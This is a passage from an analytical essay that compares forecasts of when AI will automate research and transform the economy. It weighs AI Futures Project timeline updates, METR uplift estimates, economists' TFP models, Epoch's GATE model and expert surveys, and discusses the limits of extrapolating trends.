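The first change delayed the forecast by three to five years, mostly because of a better model of how AI speeds up research rather than new observations of AI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the group now assumed a shorter doubling time for METR's time horizon.

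The latest change in the forecasts came from METR's report on Anthropic, which implies that AI alone has made progress there 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) kept only the simulated futures that matched this figure, and the median date for replacing human researchers became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

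One of the simpler methods assumes no further acceleration and still gives a date around the end of 2027, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on shrinking doubling times, but it does depend heavily on METR's estimate. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The February 2027 date deserves particular caution because, even in the group's most aggressive forecast, fewer than 4 percent of simulations had reached this pace. Something in the model is therefore probably wrong, and those few simulations may have reached it for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

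A small error in earlier estimates would also change the forecast a lot. Suppose progress with AI was 1.2 times as fast as without it in May 2026, and 1.7 times as fast in November. The extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold, in six months. If it kept growing at that rate, progress would be 9.6 times as fast by November 2027. If the May figure was actually 1.4, the same calculation would put progress at 3.1 times as fast.

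The AI Futures Project has also graded its *AI 2027* scenario against events. It first estimated that overall progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Second Thoughts pointed out that this average relied mostly on benchmark scores and data centres, while AI's speed-up of software research was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the scenario's projection. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent. It also acknowledged that, contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects and a survey had shown no rise in how much the public thought about AI. In November it calculated that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario.

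Within months, therefore, the forecast went from looking far too fast on its most important measure to looking too slow on a similar one. Such a reversal is unsurprising when a quantity grows rapidly from a low level and nobody can measure it well. Neither assessment is strong evidence about whether the rest of the scenario will happen.

### Holding economic relationships constant

Economists usually start with how much work AI affects. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a simple rule in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

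gain in TFP = share of work affected × average saving in cost

He used estimates from earlier studies that AI could affect about 20 percent of work, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of that within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all work. Experiments with AI assistants suggested that AI would cut labour costs by 27 percent, or total costs by about 14 percent. TFP would therefore rise by about 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

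Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same rule to a wider range of studies in *AI and Growth* (2024). Their results ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Multiplying three uncertain numbers can easily produce a range this wide, even without extreme values. If AI affects 60 percent of work, firms find it profitable for half of that, and costs fall by 23 percent, TFP rises by 6.9 percent over ten years, which is ten times Acemoglu's result.

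The share of profitable uses is the input most likely to change. Acemoglu's 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, and Aghion and Bunel expect falling computing costs to make many more uses profitable. They also forecast a gain of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year by assuming that AI would raise productivity as much as electricity and information technology did during their best decades. That would be a large improvement on recent growth but far from explosive.

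All these forecasts treat AI as tools that make existing work cheaper. Acemoglu's rule limits the total gain because it fixes the share of work that AI affects at 4.6 percent. Even if AI did that work for free, output would rise by only about 5 percent under the weak-links formula with an elasticity of 0.5. His forecast is reasonable for AI with the abilities of 2023, but AI can already do much more.

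In Epoch AI's GATE model, the share of tasks AI can do rises as developers use more effective compute, and the extra output makes further investment in chips worthwhile. If this continues until AI can do every task, the limit on output disappears and growth becomes explosive. Under GATE's median settings, AI reaches that level in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. Jones and Tonetti's simulations fall between these approaches because they let automation continue but base its speed on history.

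GATE's result is no more certain than Acemoglu's. Like Davidson's model, GATE depends on a guess about how much more compute AI needs to go from doing some tasks to doing all of them. GATE's and Acemoglu's forecasts differ mainly in whether AI's share of work stays small, so evidence about AI taking over new kinds of work should count for more than either model's output.

### Two researchers with the same evidence

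Ege Erdil, one of GATE's creators, doesn't expect explosive growth soon. On an Epoch AI podcast in 2025, he gave a median estimate of about 35 years until economic growth exceeds 5 percent a year for a couple of years in a row. His colleague Matthew Barnett's median estimate was 10 to 15 years.

Barnett's median estimate was that growth of 30 percent was 20 years away or slightly more. He was only 70 to 80 percent sure that cheap AI with all human abilities would produce such growth at all. Doubt about the economics pushes back the median date even if the forecast for the technology stays the same. If there is a 25 percent chance that the growth never happens, the median is the date by which it has happened in two thirds of the scenarios where it happens at all, rather than half.

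Erdil and Barnett both expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary work rather than from a small number of brilliant artificial scientists. Both had seen AI fail at simple things. Claude took about 72 hours to leave an early cave in a Pokémon game, though it had absorbed many guides to the game, and Barnett watched an AI agent get stuck in loops on ordinary web pages.

They disagreed about how to extrapolate from this record. Erdil saw very fast progress in mathematics and programming, but no comparable trend in carrying out a plan and adapting it when circumstances change. He also thought evolution gave a clue about which abilities would be hard for machines. Computers needed about 100,000 times as much computation to play chess like a world champion as to play like a medium club player. Such a wide gap between people suggests that evolution never refined chess ability. People differ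 much less in how well they handle objects or manage everyday tasks, so evolution probably did refine those abilities, and they may be harder for machines to match.

Barnett was more impressed by how many barriers AI had overcome in ten years, including games, language and mathematics, and thought only one or two major ones might remain. Erdil replied that the computing power behind those advances had grown about a billionfold, and that companies couldn't repeat that growth in the next ten years. He also expected new barriers to appear as AI overcame the old ones.

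METR's time horizon has since provided the kind of trend Erdil said was missing, at least for long software tasks. This weakens his argument about work done on a computer, but has little bearing on physical work. He had already found he was too pessimistic about mathematics and AI companies' revenue. In 2023 he expected leading companies to take about ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion, and by 2025 he thought they would get there in 2028 or 2029. He had also shortened his forecast for AI that could do any remote job from 40 years to 30.

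Barnett asked Erdil why he didn't "update all the way". If a forecaster can predict that new evidence will keep shortening their timeline, it should already be shorter. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised his views often enough to show a bias. That was a fair defence in 2025, but each further surprise in the same direction weakens it.

### What surveys and past forecasts add

Surveys of experts combine many such judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defined AGI as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date, assuming this happens, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters,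 people with unusually good forecasting records.

These dates can mislead because they leave out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The experts' median answers imply about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The definition is also strict, since a single occupation that is hard to automate would delay the date.

In an earlier survey, from 2023, AI academics gave a median of either 2047 or 2116 for AGI, depending on the definition, according to the AI Futures Project. Their answers also depended on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a certain year or the year by which it would reach a certain probability. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. That is a good reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the survey dates, but we can't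 convert benchmark errors directly into years.

Detailed models have made large mistakes too. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson based their forecasts on growth in spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Alexander that found them close on spending and chips but far off on algorithms, which had improved by about 200 percent a year instead of the predicted 30 percent. Over five years, that is a 243-fold gain instead of a 3.7-fold one. Cotra's estimate came mainly from one paper about image recognition, so she had extended a real trend to a field where it didn't apply. Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI, but with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

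Like the AI Futures Project, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, underestimated AI's recent acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised by METR's figure. Most of the mistaken forecasts described here underestimated the pace of progress, though the original *AI 2027* model overestimated AI's early contribution to research.

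### Error ranges and early signs

When progress is continuous, forecasters can estimate their own errors by testing a method on past data and seeing how fast its mistakes grow. But their forecasts can still span a wide range of dates. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that AI would take over all coding by mid-2027, put his median at mid-2032, and left a 10 percent chance that it would happen after 2085. That range extends about ten times as far after the median as before it. If AI doesn't take over all coding while spending is growing quickly, progress will probably slow and the chance of it happening in any given year will fall.

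New evidence can widen a forecast as well as narrow it. In a discussion of the model, the AI Futures Project expected to become a little more confident if AI seemed to be arriving sooner, and possibly less confident if it seemed to be arriving later, because the remaining uncertainty would then cover more years.

If economic growth accelerates continuously, it should give some warning before the largest changes. Christiano's test requires world output to double in four years before it doubles in one. Growth would reach 5 percent, the threshold that Erdil and Barnett used, even earlier. On a hyperbolic curve, growth takes about 33 years to rise from 5 to 30 percent if p = 1.5, about 17 years if p = 2, and about eight if p = 3, so the warning could be fairly short.

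Measures closer to AI research should change sooner. Research speed inside AI companies would probably rise first, followed by revenue from AI and then output per hour in the industries that use it. The AI Futures Project thinks AI that could automate all white-collar work may arrive before 2028, so anyone who waited for national growth statistics might learn of it too late to prepare. But faster AI research alone is weak evidence of an economic boom, because every later step depends on firms and customers.

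A lack of warning signs of transformation is hard to interpret, because growth near 2 percent today fits the forecasts of Acemoglu, Erdil and Barnett equally well. It also fits Yudkowsky's view that the economy could look ordinary until very late. If growth were still near 2 percent in the late 2030s, that would start to be evidence against Barnett's forecast.

### Limits on extending a trend

A trend can seem to end because the measure has reached its limit, as METR's current set of tasks has. Forecasters then have to switch to another measure, such as uplift or revenue, and the new trend may have a different slope. The share of research tasks that Claude leads cannot exceed 100 percent, so a straight line through its recent rise will eventually fail. It may fail before the share reaches that limit if the remaining tasks are the hardest.

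Trends in revenue and investment also have limits. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project calculated that leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would pass $100 trillion, close to the world's current annual output, around the end of 2031. The group gave this extrapolation some weight, but noted that every earlier fast-growing technology industry had eventually levelled off. Similarly, if investment in AI started at $500 billion a year and tripled annually, it would exceed today's world output within five years.

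Progress would continue if investment slowed, but the doubling time could lengthen. If computing power and better algorithms contribute equally to growth in the time horizon, and growth in computing power stops, a four-month doubling time would become eight months. Going from 16 hours to a working month would then take 27 months instead of 14. The slowdown could be larger if finding better algorithms requires more computing power for experiments. A growing economy could raise the limit on investment, as it does in GATE, but only if AI starts to increase output before funding runs short.

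Rules and voluntary pauses can also change the pace of progress. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI's capabilities more slowly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. A pause in training would delay more capable models, but firms could keep finding uses for existing ones, so productivity could keep rising while progress on AI benchmarks stopped.

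Forecasts can affect these decisions. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in a coming transformation makes companies and countries race to be first, which could make it come sooner. Lifland and colleagues hope for the opposite effect and use their forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause. Their dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if companies pause and automated AI researchers don't arrive by the end of 2027, the forecast won't necessarily have been wrong.
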